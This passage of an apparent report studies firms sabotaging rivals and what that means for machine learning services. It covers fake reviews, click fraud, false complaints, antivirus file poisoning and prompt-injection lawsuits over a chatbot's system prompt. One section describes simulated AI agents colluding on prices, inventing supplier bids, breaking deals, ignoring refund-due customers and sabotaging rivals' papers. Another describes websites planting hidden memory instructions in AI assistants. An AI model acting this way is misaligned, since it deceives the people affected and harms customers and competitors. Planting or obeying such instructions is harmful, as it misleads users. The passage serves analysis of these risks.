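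All these students risked small sums, and nobody could sue or dismiss them. The sports studies involve professionals and much larger prizes. Chowdhury and Gürtler summarise research which found that Spanish football teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls after the reward for a win rose from two league points to three. In British horse racing, riders obstruct one another more often in handicap races, where the best horses carry extra weight to make the field more even. Both results agree with the theory that larger prizes and closer contests encourage sabotage. But a company that attacked a rival's servers would risk far more than a footballer who commits a foul, which usually leads only to a free kick.

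### AI agents as competitors

Companies have begun to let AI agents choose suppliers and write product descriptions, so an agent could decide to sabotage a competitor without being told to. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a simulation in which several models manage competing vending machines for a year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email one another under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude had invented supplier bids, broken agreements with the other agents and ignored complaints from customers who were due refunds.

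Most of this is dishonest dealing rather than sabotage. Breaking a price agreement wins customers in the ordinary way, by charging less. In an earlier run that came closer to sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel and misdirected its competitors, Futurism reported. Bad advice can raise a competitor's costs without improving the adviser's own machine.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) measured how often AI agents choose sabotage. Fifty agents played researchers who submitted papers and reviewed one another's work over ten rounds. Two groups of five were allies. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the underlying model, allied agents sabotaged outsiders' papers in 75 to 80 per cent of the cases where they could, depending on the rules. Agents without allies did so in 12 to 20 per cent. In one variation, the rate among allied agents fell to 39 per cent, still higher than among agents without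 allies. The agents' instructions listed sabotage as an option and stated the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would think of it unprompted.

When nobody suggests sabotage, agents seem to exaggerate their own merits instead. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI sellers rewrote the descriptions of software tools, and AI buyers chose from the descriptions alone. The sellers advertised information that their tools did not supply and copied the wording of the most popular competitors. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports agents that cut prices below their own costs, and tests a single agent that poses as many separate sellers. Pricing below cost can drive a competitor out of the market, but it can also be a mistake. These are all simulations, in which the agents had no legal advice and no real business at risk.

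### Fake reviews of hotels

Online reviews provide the best measurements of sabotage between real companies. Neither review sites nor researchers can easily tell a fake review from an angry guest's. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) gets around this by comparing two websites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia only accepted reviews from people who had booked a room at the hotel through its site, so a fake review there cost at least the price of a night's stay.

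A bad hotel should get bad reviews on both sites, so the researchers looked at the gap between each hotel's reviews on the two. TripAdvisor's users might be harsher, which would widen the gap for every hotel. To remove that effect, the researchers compared hotels whose neighbours had different incentives to cheat. They expected the most cheating from independent hotels whose owners had no other hotels, because a chain would risk the reputation of all its hotels if one were caught.

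These invented figures illustrate the method:

| | Bad reviews on TripAdvisor | Bad reviews on Expedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel next to a small independent | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hotel with no close neighbour | 15% | 12% | 3 points |

The three-point gap for the isolated hotel reflects differences between the two sites' users. The other five points are the estimated effect of having a neighbour with a motive to cheat. For a hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, five points would be six reviews.

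Mayzlin and colleagues examined nearly 3,000 American hotels, which averaged about 120 TripAdvisor reviews each. They estimated that a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. They also estimated that independent hotels with small owners had about seven more fake positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners, so by these estimates sabotage was nearly as common as self-promotion.

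The estimate assumes that a small independent neighbour affects genuine guests in the same way on both sites. This assumption could fail if, for instance, TripAdvisor attracted travellers who like independent hotels and judge a chain hotel more harshly when there is an appealing independent one next door. The method also measures only differences, so it would detect nothing if every hotel posted the same number of fake reviews about its neighbours. It can't identify who posted the fake reviews in any particular case, so it would be useless as evidence against a single hotel.

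### Fake reviews of restaurants

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) instead used reviews filtered out by Yelp as a rough measure of fraud. The review site's software removes suspicious reviews from a business's main page but leaves them available to read. The researchers collected more than 316,000 reviews of Boston-area restaurants, about 16 per cent of which had been filtered out, and followed each restaurant over time.

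Restaurants received more unfavourable filtered reviews when they faced more competition from nearby independent restaurants that served similar food. Extra competition from restaurants with a different cuisine had no such effect. This is expected from the diversion ratio, since a diner who gives up on one Thai restaurant is more likely to go to another than to a steakhouse. Favourable filtered reviews were more common when a restaurant had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and less common for chains.

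The filter flags some genuine reviews and misses some fake ones, and Luca and Zervas assume that its error rates do not change when a competitor opens nearby. This is plausible, but it could be wrong. A new restaurant might attract food enthusiasts who open Yelp accounts and write a few harsh reviews of restaurants across the neighbourhood, and the filter may well flag those reviews because the accounts are new. To check their measure, Luca and Zervas also studied businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught trying to buy reviews, and found similar patterns. These businesses wanted praise for themselves, so the check supports the findings on self-promotion more than those on sabotage.

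The gain from a few fake reviews is probably small. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, Luca estimated that one more star on Yelp raises a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. If a restaurant with sales of $1m a year has 114 reviews that average four stars, six fake one-star reviews would lower the average to 3.85 and reduce its sales by $7,500 to $13,500 a year. If a fifth of those lost sales went to the saboteur, at a profit margin of 30 per cent, the saboteur would earn $450 to $810 a year.

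Even a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 penalty would cost $500 on average and cancel most of this gain. So owners who post such reviews presumably expect never to face a penalty, or they overestimate the benefit. They may also dislike their competitors, as some of the students seem to have done.

### Fake clicks

Fake clicks on adverts waste a competitor's budget. Search engines usually charge advertisers for each click, and advertisers set a daily spending limit. If a locksmith pays $10 per click and sets a limit of $100, ten clicks from a competitor use up the day's budget. The locksmith's advert then disappears until the next day, and the competitor's advert may move up the page.

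In *Click Fraud*, Wilbur and Zhu (2009) worked out that if everyone knows 10 per cent of clicks are fake, advertisers bid 10 per cent less for each click, and neither the outcome of the auction nor the search engine's revenue changes. If advertisers are unsure how much fraud there is, the search engine may gain or lose. It can profit from undetected fraud when few advertisers compete for the same search, because the winner keeps paying for worthless clicks. When many compete, they protect themselves by cutting their budgets.

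The platform therefore has less reason than the victim to stop the attack. A provider that charges per query is in a similar position if an attacker generates queries at a client's expense, as in the tests that made reasoning models waste tokens.

Nobody seems to know how much click fraud comes from competitors. Website owners who host adverts can also click on them to earn commission, and automated programs click for many reasons. These clicks look much the same to the advertiser as clicks from competitors. Search engines identify some fake clicks and don't charge for them, which limits the damage from careless attackers but also removes some of the evidence.

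### False complaints

Large marketplaces and search engines can't examine every complaint by hand, so they often use software to decide what to remove or whom to suspend. A seller can harm a competitor by triggering those penalties against it.

Bursztein (2018), who worked on preventing abuse at Google, calls this feedback weaponization in *Attacks against machine learning*. He says attackers do it to take down competitors, take revenge or cover their tracks. His examples include a black market forum post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, and a 2017 case in which users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. The 4chan case shows how easily a crowd can abuse a rating system, but the crowd wasn't a business rival.

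Bursztein gives no figures for attacks by competitors. The only attacks he counts were by spammers who wanted to get their own messages through Gmail's spam filter. Between November 2017 and early 2018, they ran at least four large campaigns in which they reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Both kinds of attack corrupt the examples from which a filter learns, so a platform that sees a burst of false reports has to work out who benefits.

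In a market with automatic penalties, fake praise can do more harm than a bad review. Bursztein warns that an account with hundreds of fake likes did not necessarily buy them, because attackers also promote other people's content in the hope that Google will punish its owner. Josh Dzieza reported a similar case in The Verge's *Prime and Punishment* (2018). A man selling rifle scopes on Amazon found that one had received 16 five-star reviews overnight. He reported them as suspicious, and Amazon later suspended him for manipulating reviews.

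Copyright complaints are another way to sabotage a competitor. Urban and Quilter (2006), in *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?*, examined requests to remove pages from Google's search results. Businesses had sent 57 per cent of them against apparent competitors. Some of these complaints may have been valid, since competitors also copy one another's text and photographs. About 30 per cent of all the notices in the study, including those sent to other companies, raised an obvious legal question, such as whether copyright covered the material.

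Some complainants have operated on a much larger scale. In November 2023, Google sued two men, accusing them of using at least 65 accounts to file false copyright complaints against more than 117,000 web addresses, including those of competing online shops. If the accusation is true, a small business with almost no budget got thousands of competitors' pages removed from the search results.

Bursztein recommends that platforms check whether feedback is genuine and combine it with other evidence before imposing any penalty. This takes longer, and customers of a dishonest seller may lose money in the meantime.

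The victims of these complaints are marketplace sellers, who don't fit neatly into the division between providers and clients because they are the ones the model evaluates. They didn't choose the model and usually can't replace it, and the marketplace may hardly notice when the model is wrong about one seller in thousands. A company that buys a demand forecast can at least check it against its own sales figures.

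### Instructions planted in AI assistants

Companies now try to influence AI assistants too. *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, published by Microsoft's security researchers in February 2026, describes websites with buttons that offer to summarise a page with an AI assistant. Some of the buttons also gave the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. A stored instruction could affect the assistant's answers to later, unrelated questions. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such instructions from 31 ordinary businesses in 14 industries.

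This is self-promotion, because the instructions praised the company that planted them and didn't tell the assistant to avoid or criticise a named competitor. Competitors may still lose sales when an assistant recommends one accounting program and leaves out the others, but heavy advertising can have the same effect. The company also deceived the assistant's users, which is wrong whether or not competitors lose sales.

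A company could use the same method to sabotage a competitor by planting a false warning about it, but it would have reasons not to. The instruction sits on the company's own website, so anyone who finds it knows where it came from, and a false claim about a named competitor could lead to a lawsuit. In a market with many sellers, criticising one rival would also benefit all the other rivals, which is the free-riding problem Konrad described.

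Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants changed their recommendations or whether the companies sold more as a result. The count still shows that dozens of real businesses were willing to manipulate a commercial AI service when doing so was cheap and the law was unclear, which the experiments on product promotion could not establish.

### Where the comparison with machine learning services holds

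Many machine learning services, like the two hotel sites, differ in how much it costs to add false data. A chatbot that reads the open web is like TripAdvisor, because anyone can add false text for free. A demand forecaster that learns from a supermarket's sales is like Expedia, because each false record costs at least the price of a purchase. The hotel study suggests that companies sabotage one another where it is free, and much less where they have to pay. It can't show how much less, because its baseline is Expedia, the more expensive site.

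Services that learn from complaints or ratings are the most exposed. If a fraud detector treats a customer's complaint as proof of fraud, any competitor with a few accounts can supply false examples. A competitor can do the same to a chatbot that learns from users' approval or disapproval, although its votes would be a tiny share of the total if the chatbot were popular.

The evidence on who commits sabotage is harder to apply. The hotels and restaurants that seem to cheat most are small and independent, so a scandal would put only one business at risk. The companies that sell the leading AI models look more like hotel chains, because a scandal over one product would hurt all the others. A small software vendor with one product and two close competitors looks more like an independent hotel. So do many rivals of the businesses that use machine learning services, such as a shop whose next-door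 competitor relies on a forecasting service.

Fake reviews are also anonymous, and each one is trivial. By contrast, a machine learning provider usually knows which account sent a query and who paid for it, and breaking into a competitor's sales records is a serious crime in most countries. A restaurant owner who would write a false review in five minutes might never consider hiring a hacker. The laboratory results are consistent with this, since few students told the largest lie available and many more lowered a competitor's score slightly.

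Buyers also behave differently. A traveller may reject a hotel after reading two bad reviews, but a supermarket chain that spends millions on forecasting can test several vendors on its own data and ask their existing customers about them. Those checks could expose fake criticism, but the criticism could still keep the chain from testing a little-known vendor at all, and the vendor might never learn why.

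## Documented cases of firms attacking a rival's service

The studies of fake reviews estimate how much sabotage goes on among thousands of hotels, but they can't identify the individual hotels responsible. Court records and news investigations identify the companies and often the people involved, and they sometimes report what an attack cost and what the victim lost.

Of the five cases described here, only OpenEvidence's lawsuits concern a commercial machine learning service, a chatbot for doctors. The accusations against Kaspersky concern antivirus programs, which sort files into harmful and harmless much as a trained model would. The other three are analogies from ordinary digital services. ChronoPay's owner had a payment company's website overloaded, Ticketmaster staff looked at a competitor's sales data, and a St. Louis Cardinals official broke into another baseball team's database.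 These cases show what companies and their employees will do to a competitor, but not how well an attack on a model would work.

### ChronoPay and Assist

In 2010, the Russian company Assist processed payments for the airline Aeroflot. Aeroflot had put the contract out to bid, and ChronoPay was competing for it against Assist and several other processors, according to KrebsOnSecurity, the website of security journalist Brian Krebs.

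TASS reported the court's account of the attack. Pavel Vrublevsky, ChronoPay's owner, decided to get rid of Assist as a competitor. In early July he told his company's security expert to hire two brothers, who built a botnet, a network of infected computers that follow one person's commands. From 15 to 24 July, the brothers worked from a rented flat in Moscow and used the botnet to flood Assist's website with traffic, which left Aeroflot unable to sell tickets online.

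Prosecutors said that ChronoPay's security chief paid $20,000 for the attack, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2013), the same price assumed in the earlier example of two competing vendors. TASS put the damage at 15m roubles for Assist and 146m roubles for Aeroflot, or about $0.5m and $4.8m at the exchange rate of the time. By these figures, each dollar spent on the attack did about $260 of damage, and Aeroflot, the client, lost nearly ten times as much as Assist, the provider. An outage at a forecasting vendor could also hurt the client more than the vendor, since a supermarket chain may lose far more in sales than it pays for its forecasts.

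ChronoPay does not seem to have gained anything from the attack. Aeroflot gave the contract to Alfa-Bank instead of Assist, reportedly because of the downtime, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChronoPay co-founder allegedly linked to DDoS attacks*. If so, the attack led the customer to notice the failure, blame the provider and leave, which is the hardest result for a rival to bring about.

This is the free-riding problem that Konrad described. Suppose five equally strong companies were bidding for a contract with a margin of $3m. Knocking out one bidder would raise each remaining company's chance of winning from 20 to 25 per cent. The attacker would gain $150,000 on average, and the other three would gain $450,000 between them. An attack that cost $20,000 could still look worthwhile, but only if the attacker expected a penalty of less than $130,000 on average.

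In July 2013, a Moscow court sentenced Vrublevsky, who had pleaded not guilty, to two and a half years in prison. The two brothers received the same sentence, and the security chief, who had reportedly helped the investigators, received two years.

The evidence was fairly strong. One of the brothers, Igor Artimovich, confessed that Vrublevsky had paid him to attack Assist. Group-IB, a Russian computer forensics company, gave investigators details of the servers that controlled more than 10,000 infected computers.

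Krebs concludes that the conviction resulted from bribes and was not a sign that Russia had begun to crack down on cybercrime. He reports that Igor Gusev, who had founded ChronoPay with Vrublevsky and later became his bitter enemy in the illegal online medicine trade, allegedly paid corrupt officials $50,000 to start an investigation into Artimovich and his links with Vrublevsky. Leaked chat logs also show Gusev preparing to pay politicians and police more than $1.5m to have Vrublevsky prosecuted. Bribery would not make the confession false, but it suggests that an attacker without a rich enemy might never have faced trial.

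The botnet's other targets show how hard attribution would have been without a confession. Group-IB said that Artimovich's botnet had repeatedly attacked online pharmacies that competed with another, Rx-Promotion. Vrublevsky had long been rumoured to own part of Rx-Promotion, which he denied, so these attacks could look like more sabotage on his behalf. But Artimovich accused the managers of two of the targets of cheating him out of commissions, so he could also have attacked them for his own reasons.

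### Kaspersky and the false alarms

Antivirus companies compete for customers but share information about new threats. Many send suspicious files to VirusTotal, a service owned by Google that collects different companies' verdicts on each file and passes them on. Sharing lets each company recognise new viruses sooner, but also lets it copy competitors' verdicts without examining the files itself.

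In the Reuters investigation *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) reported accusations by two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a large antivirus company based in Moscow. They said Kaspersky had altered copies of common, harmless files to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. Some competitors' programs then treated the genuine files as dangerous and deleted or disabled them on customers' computers. If this happened, Kaspersky carried out a poisoning attack on its rivals.

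According to Reuters, the former employees said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks partly to punish smaller companies that he believed were copying his software. "Eugene considered this stealing," one of them said. They said the wish to gain market share also influenced the choice of targets. By their account, Kaspersky assigned researchers to the work for weeks or months at a time, off and on for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013.

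Kaspersky reportedly chose Microsoft as one of its targets because many smaller companies followed Microsoft's verdicts. A false alarm from Microsoft could spread to many competitors at once, which would reduce free riding.

Kaspersky denied the accusation, telling Reuters that it had never run a secret campaign to trick competitors into false alarms and that such actions were unethical and dishonest. It said that it had also been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party tricked its software into flagging harmless files from the Chinese internet company Tencent, the Russian email service Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Kaspersky believed that no antivirus company was behind the attacks, because such attacks would damage the whole industry.

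That argument has some force, since antivirus companies depend on public trust as much as Bitcoin businesses do. But an attacking company would bear only part of the damage to its industry and could keep the customers it won from its victims, so the attack could still be profitable.

Other companies confirmed that someone had planted misleading files. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers called to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined the software for a printer. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's research on malicious software, took about six hours to discover that someone had inserted harmful code into a copy of the printer file, and that the program could not tell the copy from the original. His team later found thousands of files altered in the same way.

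AVG's former chief technology officer said waves of such files arrived about four times a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found altered network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected skilled virus writers who "wanted to have some fun". None of these companies identified the culprit, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

#### The 2010 test and Dr.Web's

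Kaspersky had already shown publicly that its competitors copied verdicts. For a test it presented in Moscow in January 2010, someone created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared all ten dangerous. Reuters wrote that Kaspersky made the files, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015) wrote that a German computer magazine did.

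The test proves that Kaspersky knew about the weakness and resented the copying, but not that it later exploited the weakness in secret. Kaspersky used files that nobody depended on and announced the result, whereas the alleged campaign would have damaged software that people were using.

Boris Sharov, the head of Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, had run a similar experiment. Dr.Web sent slightly altered but harmless files to a testing laboratory and said that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway. A week later, half of all the products did, although Dr.Web had never called the files malicious.

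Sharov doubted the accusation against Kaspersky. He argued that the method could fool only a company that did not analyse files itself, and he questioned why the anonymous sources had come forward while relations between Russia and the United States were worsening. His opinion carries some weight because a competitor would normally gain from Kaspersky's disgrace. But Dr.Web had run a similar test, so he also had a reason to want people to see such tests as harmless. His first argument does not clear Kaspersky, since the former employees accused Kaspersky of attacking exactly the companies that copied.

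The accusation remains unproven because it rests on two anonymous sources and Kaspersky firmly denied it. Nobody has published an estimate of what Kaspersky would have gained. Security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem by 2015, partly because companies accepted one another's verdicts less readily and were spending more on checks. Whoever planted the files therefore raised the industry's costs, but also gave companies that copied verdicts a reason to do their own work, which would have suited any company tired of being copied.

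Machine learning providers face the same temptation. A provider that suspects a competitor of distilling its model could mix false answers with the true ones. A competitor that relied more on copying would suffer more damage. The provider would also risk misleading its own customers, just as the altered files disabled people's printers.

### Ticketmaster and CrowdSurge

CrowdSurge competed with Ticketmaster by helping musicians sell tickets to their fans before the general sale. In 2013, a former CrowdSurge employee joined Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company. The next year, this person gave Ticketmaster executives several sets of usernames and passwords for an online tool that CrowdSurge's clients used to track ticket sales. At one company meeting, the former employee logged in to the tool in front of at least 14 colleagues. The US Justice Department gave this account when it announced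 a criminal settlement with Ticketmaster in December 2020.

Ticketmaster also monitored draft sales pages that CrowdSurge had not yet announced, to see which musicians were about to use CrowdSurge and try to dissuade them. Prosecutors said one executive aimed to choke off CrowdSurge and win back one of its most important clients.

The intrusion into CrowdSurge was spying rather than sabotage, because the company's service kept working. The information was still useful for taking its customers. The closest equivalent in machine learning would be a vendor using an old password to read a competitor's account records, learning which clients were about to sign, and offering them a discount.

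Ticketmaster spent almost nothing on the intrusions, since the former employee already had the passwords, but it later paid a $10m fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree to drop the charges if a company meets certain conditions. The former head of the division involved had pleaded guilty in 2019. Songkick, which had merged with CrowdSurge, also sued, and Live Nation settled for $110m in 2018. That lawsuit included much broader claims about monopoly, so only part of the settlement can be attributed to the intrusions.

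The Ticketmaster case is among the best proved, because the company accepted responsibility. It is unclear what Ticketmaster gained, because although CrowdSurge's business did not survive, Ticketmaster already dominated ticket sales and had many lawful ways to pressure a small competitor.

Nearly seven years passed between the first use of the passwords and the fine. For a company that expects to earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a $10m fine seven years away is equivalent to about $5.1m today. If the company also thought it had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be about $257,000, which could be less than the value of winning one important client.

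### The Cardinals and the Astros

The closest case to an attack by a client's rival comes from baseball. The Houston Astros kept their scouting reports, player statistics and notes on possible trades in a private database called Ground Control, and used it to decide which players to acquire. The Astros ran this analytics system themselves, so there was no separate provider, but a competitor wanted to see what it contained.

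According to the Justice Department, Christopher Correa of the St. Louis Cardinals got into the Houston Astros' database by guessing a former colleague's password. The colleague had handed over a work laptop and its password before leaving for the Astros, and Correa guessed a similar password for the colleague's new account. In 2013 and 2014, he read the Astros' rankings of players they might recruit and their notes on trade talks. When the Astros moved the database to a new address and reset everyone's passwords, Correa found the new details in an employee's email and used them to get back in.

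Correa, by then the Cardinals' scouting director, pleaded guilty to five charges in January 2016. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $279,000 in compensation. For sentencing, prosecutors and defence lawyers agreed on an estimated intended loss of about $1.7m, though the Astros may have lost less.

Major League Baseball also punished the Cardinals, although it did not find that anyone at the club besides Correa was responsible. In 2017, it ordered the club to give the Astros $2m and its first two picks in that year's draft, in which teams take turns choosing new players. It also banned Correa for life. An employer can therefore bear much of the punishment for an attack even if it knew nothing about it.

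Correa said he had gone into the database to find out whether former colleagues had taken the Cardinals' data to Houston. Kaspersky's former employees described a similar grievance. Someone who believes a competitor has already cheated may find it easier to justify an attack.

Correa read the Astros' data but did not change it, perhaps partly because 30 teams choose from the same young players. If he had corrupted the Astros' rankings and made them pick badly, the other 28 teams would have shared the benefit with the Cardinals, whereas reading the rankings helped only the Cardinals. Changes to the rankings would also have been easier to notice, and discovery would have ended his access.

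There seems to be no public case of a company corrupting a rival's forecasts so that the rival would stock, price or recruit badly. The closest cases are fake clicks and false complaints on online platforms, which don't change what the victim believes about its own market.

### OpenEvidence and its competitors

OpenEvidence runs a free, ad-funded chatbot that uses medical journals to answer doctors' questions. The market is growing fast. Investors valued OpenEvidence at $1bn in February 2025 and $12bn in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). One competitor, Pathway Medical, was a small company in Montreal. Another, Doximity, runs a professional network for doctors and sells them an AI assistant.

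The dispute was about OpenEvidence's system prompt, the written instructions that a company gives a language model to control how it answers. Users don't normally see these instructions. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed against Pathway that February, describes the system prompt as the product of years of investment and experiment. Only a handful of OpenEvidence's employees could see the text. Obtaining the prompt through the chatbot would be a form of extraction, since the prompt is part of the service, but it would be a much smaller theft than copying the model.

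The complaint alleges that one of Pathway's founders opened an account in September 2024 with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida. This gave him unlimited use of a service that allows the general public only two questions a week. In November, he allegedly sent dozens of messages that mixed medical questions with requests for the service's hidden instructions. This technique, which security researchers call prompt injection, is input manipulation in the terms used here.

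OpenEvidence sent Pathway a letter in December demanding that it stop. OpenEvidence says Pathway then used the service once more, while OpenEvidence was still blocking the accounts it suspected.

The account was free and typing a few dozen messages takes perhaps an hour, so legal risk would be almost the only drawback of such an attempt. The measured harm was small. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking the accounts. It also claimed to have lost customers and revenue, but gave no figures.

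OpenEvidence said it believed Pathway had obtained all or part of the chatbot's instructions, but that the full extent of what Pathway had obtained was unclear. The complaint does not establish that the chatbot ever revealed its instructions. A provider can see in its logs what an attacker asked for and how the model answered, but not what the attacker did with the answers or whether the attacker used other accounts that the provider has not linked to it.

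Pathway replied that the messages were "benign" and that it had sent them in good faith. It compared them to benchmarking, which means testing how well a competitor's product performs. OpenEvidence agreed that benchmarking is widely accepted and likened it to buying a competitor's soda and tasting it, but compared prompt injection to sneaking into the competitor's factory to get the recipe.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A person who types a question into a chatbot is using the service normally, and the chatbot can refuse to answer. But using a stranger's identification number to open the account, if that happened, is harder to defend as testing.

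#### Three lawsuits and a takeover

In June 2025, OpenEvidence sued two more competitors, Doximity and Veracity Health. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, OpenEvidence claimed that Doximity's engineers had posed as doctors to get the chatbot to reveal proprietary code. OpenEvidence also sued two of Doximity's senior staff personally. Van Alstin reports in *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other* that Doximity denied the accusations.

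At the end of July, Doximity bought Pathway. Doximity valued the purchase at $36.3m in its accounts, including $26.7m in cash. Van Alstin gives a price of $63m, which is close to the total counting all the shares that Doximity granted or promised to Pathway's staff.

The accounts also put a rough upper limit on what Pathway could have saved by copying. Doximity valued all of Pathway's technology at $18.7m, based on what another company would have to spend to build something equally useful. Pathway developed most of this technology itself, as far as anyone has shown, so anything it may have learned from OpenEvidence's instructions presumably saved it a small fraction of that amount, though this could still be far more than the cost of a few dozen messages.

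After the takeover, OpenEvidence dropped its separate case against Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence said that pursuing the same allegations in the Doximity case would be more efficient, and it kept the right to sue again. A few days later, it added Pathway to that case.

At the same time, OpenEvidence withdrew its claim that Doximity had taken trade secrets, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of Doximity's annual report. The remaining claims were mainly that the defendants had entered the service without permission, broken its terms of use and profited unfairly. The case then depended less on whether anyone had obtained the hidden instructions. OpenEvidence may have found that hard to prove, though companies also drop claims for tactical reasons.

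Doximity countersued OpenEvidence in September 2025 for false advertising, defamation and breaches of Massachusetts consumer law. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) reports Doximity's argument that OpenEvidence was using the courts "to stifle fair competition". By November, Doximity and Pathway were accusing OpenEvidence of a campaign of deceit and harassment against its competitors.

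If that were true, the lawsuits would be a way to raise rivals' costs. A small company has to pay lawyers whether or not it did anything wrong, and potential customers may hear only about the accusation. OpenEvidence sued three competitors within five months. But a company that had found three competitors trying to obtain its instructions would do the same, so the number of lawsuits doesn't show which side was right.

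In January 2026, the judge dismissed one of OpenEvidence's claims and two of Pathway's counterclaims. He let the rest proceed, including all of Doximity's counterclaims. At that stage, a judge decides only whether a claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true.

OpenEvidence settled with Veracity Health in autumn 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025) and with Doximity in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). The only one of the five cases that concerns a language model therefore ended before either side had to prove its facts, and no court decided whether the competitors obtained anything useful.

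### Conditions that the cases share

| Accused and target | Machine learning? | Conduct | Gain to the accused | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoPay's owner, Assist | No | Overloading a payment service | Apparently none | Conviction and a confession |
| Kaspersky, other antivirus companies | Close analogy | Planting misleading files | Unknown | Two anonymous sources, denied |
| Ticketmaster, CrowdSurge | No | Reading sales data | Unknown | Company accepted responsibility |
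| Cardinals official, Astros | No | Reading scouting data | Unknown | Guilty plea |
| Pathway and Doximity, OpenEvidence | Yes | Seeking hidden instructions | Unknown | Allegations, settled |

The attacks took little money, and most took little skill. The largest known payment is ChronoPay's $20,000. Correa and Ticketmaster used passwords that came from people who had changed employers, and Pathway allegedly typed questions into a public website. Only the campaign that Kaspersky's former employees described would have required experts to study how competitors' software worked. A provider worried about competitors might therefore learn more from checking who still has a working password than from testing its model against the most advanced attacks in published research.

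Most of the accused wanted information. Only two cases involved claims that somebody had set out to damage a competitor's service: the ChronoPay case, in which a court found that this had happened, and the accusation against Kaspersky. This pattern fits the theory of free riding, since stolen information benefits only the thief.

The person said to be responsible was often a founder or an owner, as at ChronoPay, Kaspersky and Pathway. A founder can order an attack without anyone's permission and keeps much of any profit. Founders may also take competition more personally than hired managers, although they have more to lose if the company is disgraced.

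The larger organisations were held responsible for what their employees did. Ticketmaster promoted the former CrowdSurge employee and gave them a raise after its executives had seen the stolen data, whereas Correa seems to have kept his intrusions secret from the Cardinals.

Proving that a company was behind its employees' conduct can be the hardest part of a case. In June 2026, a US judge dismissed a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. The judge said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The dispute did not involve an attack on a service, but the same lack of proof would protect a company if its employee attacked a competitor and no emails or payments implicated the employer.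 There was such evidence against ChronoPay, which left a payment and a witness, and against Ticketmaster, which demonstrated the stolen logins at a meeting.

### Why the known cases may mislead

Attacks that are easy to notice are more likely to become public. Aeroflot was bound to notice that it could not sell tickets online for ten days, but a retailer whose forecasts became slightly worse might blame the weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies carried out 20 overload attacks and 80 subtle corruptions of data. If a quarter of the overload attacks became public but only 1 per cent of the corruptions did, the public would hear of five overload attacks and about one corruption. Overload attacks would make up more than 80 per cent of known cases but only 20 per cent of all attacks.

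Persistent attackers are also more likely to be caught. If each intrusion has a 2 per cent chance of exposure, a person who goes in 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of being caught. Correa and Ticketmaster's staff both returned repeatedly over many months. A competitor who looked at a price list only once would be unlikely to appear in any court record.

Known cases may make attacks look less profitable than they are. When an attacker wins the contract and nobody finds out, the result looks like ordinary success, while the expense of investigations and fines appears only in cases that come to light. ChronoPay's failure to win Aeroflot's business shows how an attack can go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often attacks fail.

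The chance of exposure also depends on whether the attacker has quarrelled with someone who knows about the attack. Vrublevsky's former partner was apparently willing to spend more than $1.5m, or 75 times what the attack had cost, to put him in prison. Former employees made the accusation against Kaspersky, and other companies may have avoided such accusations by treating their employees better or letting fewer people know.

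Some victims prefer not to find out who attacked them. Batchelder told his staff at Microsoft not to look for whoever had planted the altered files. He thought the attacker's identity didn't really matter, because the whole industry had relied too much on trust and he wanted to fix that. This was probably a sensible use of his team's time, but it meant that Microsoft never named anyone responsible for the thousands of planted files it knew about.

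Public accusations can also make sabotage seem more common than it is. A company that accuses a competitor of an attack may win sympathy, hurt the competitor's reputation or explain away its own failures. It can easily make ambitious claims at the start of a lawsuit, and a settlement can end the case before anyone has to prove them. Counting OpenEvidence's three lawsuits as three confirmed attacks would mean relying entirely on the word of a company that competed with all the defendants.

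## Unauthorised copying of frontier models by rival developers

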